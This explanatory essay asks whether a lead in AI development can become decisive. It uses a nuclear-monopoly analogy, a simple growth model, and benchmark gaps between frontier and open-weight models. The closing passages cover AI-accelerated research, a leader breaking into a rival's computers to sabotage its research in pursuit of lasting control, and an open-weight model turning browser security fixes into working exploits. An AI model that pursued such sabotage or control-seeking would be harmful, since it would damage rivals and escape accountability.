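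Restraint was another reason. Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviets had a bomb, but President Truman refused. A more ruthless government might have gained more from the monopoly, though with terrible consequences.

A rival can take away much of a lead's value before it catches up. In 1950, the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about 5, but the Soviets didn't need to match the American arsenal to make an attack on them dangerous.

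### When does a lead grow?

Let G be the leader's advantage, measured as the percentage by which its strength exceeds its rival's. Each year reinvestment adds a fraction ρ (rho) of the lead, while imitation, espionage and the rival's own efforts remove a fraction c. The lead a year later is

G × (1 + ρ − c)

so it grows if ρ is larger than c. A lead that starts at 10 percent changes as follows:

| ρ | c | After 5 years | After 10 years |
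|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 16% | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | 3% | 1% |

A lead can also last without growing. If the leader in the second row gains another 2 percentage points every year for an unrelated reason, such as better universities, its lead stays at 10 percent.

In reality, ρ and c change over time. A larger lead gives rivals more to copy and more reason to unite against the leader. But it may let the leader hire the best people, guard its secrets better or sabotage its rivals.

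### How far apart are AI developers?

The top AI companies are very close in capability. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index imply that Google and OpenAI took the lead from each other four times between November 2025 and March 2026. Most of these leads were about one point, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores. Meta's best model in April scored about the same as Anthropic's best model had two months earlier.

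The largest of these leads lasted only 23 days. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 3.5 points above OpenAI's GPT-5, and OpenAI then caught up with GPT-5.2.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the gap in hacking and other cyber skills was six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be more accurate because developers can't train their models on the questions.

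Gaps in months can also mislead. Epoch's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. All these comparisons use models that outsiders could test, so a company that kept its best model to itself would be further ahead than they suggest.

The need for computing power favors the leaders in some ways. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and few newcomers can spend on that scale. A company with a popular model can also use the revenue to buy more chips. Unlike a singer's recording, an AI model uses computing power every time it serves a customer, so a company short of chips may lose customers to its rivals.

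But the developer that uses the most computing doesn't always have the best model. By Epoch's rough estimates, xAI used about eight times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. The Chinese company Moonshot used about a tenth as much as OpenAI and came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after its release. Followers can use less computing because they know which methods worked, and some train their models on better models' answers, a technique called distillation.

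Leads also shrink because researchers change employers and publish papers, investors are willing to finance several competitors, and customers and governments have reason to support a second supplier. A model that is months behind can still be very useful, including to attackers. Epoch found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

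The case that a small lead could become decisive rests mostly on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose two companies are four months apart and AI makes research ten times as fast at both. The follower is still four months behind, but that gap now equals 40 months of research at the old pace. If only the leader's research speeds up, the gap in months grows as well.

Even then, the leader would have to use its advantage before the follower caught up. Four months might be long enough to break into a rival's computers and sabotage its research, but it is too short to build many factories or raise an army. A company that wanted lasting control would therefore have to slow its rivals down or get a government to slow them down.
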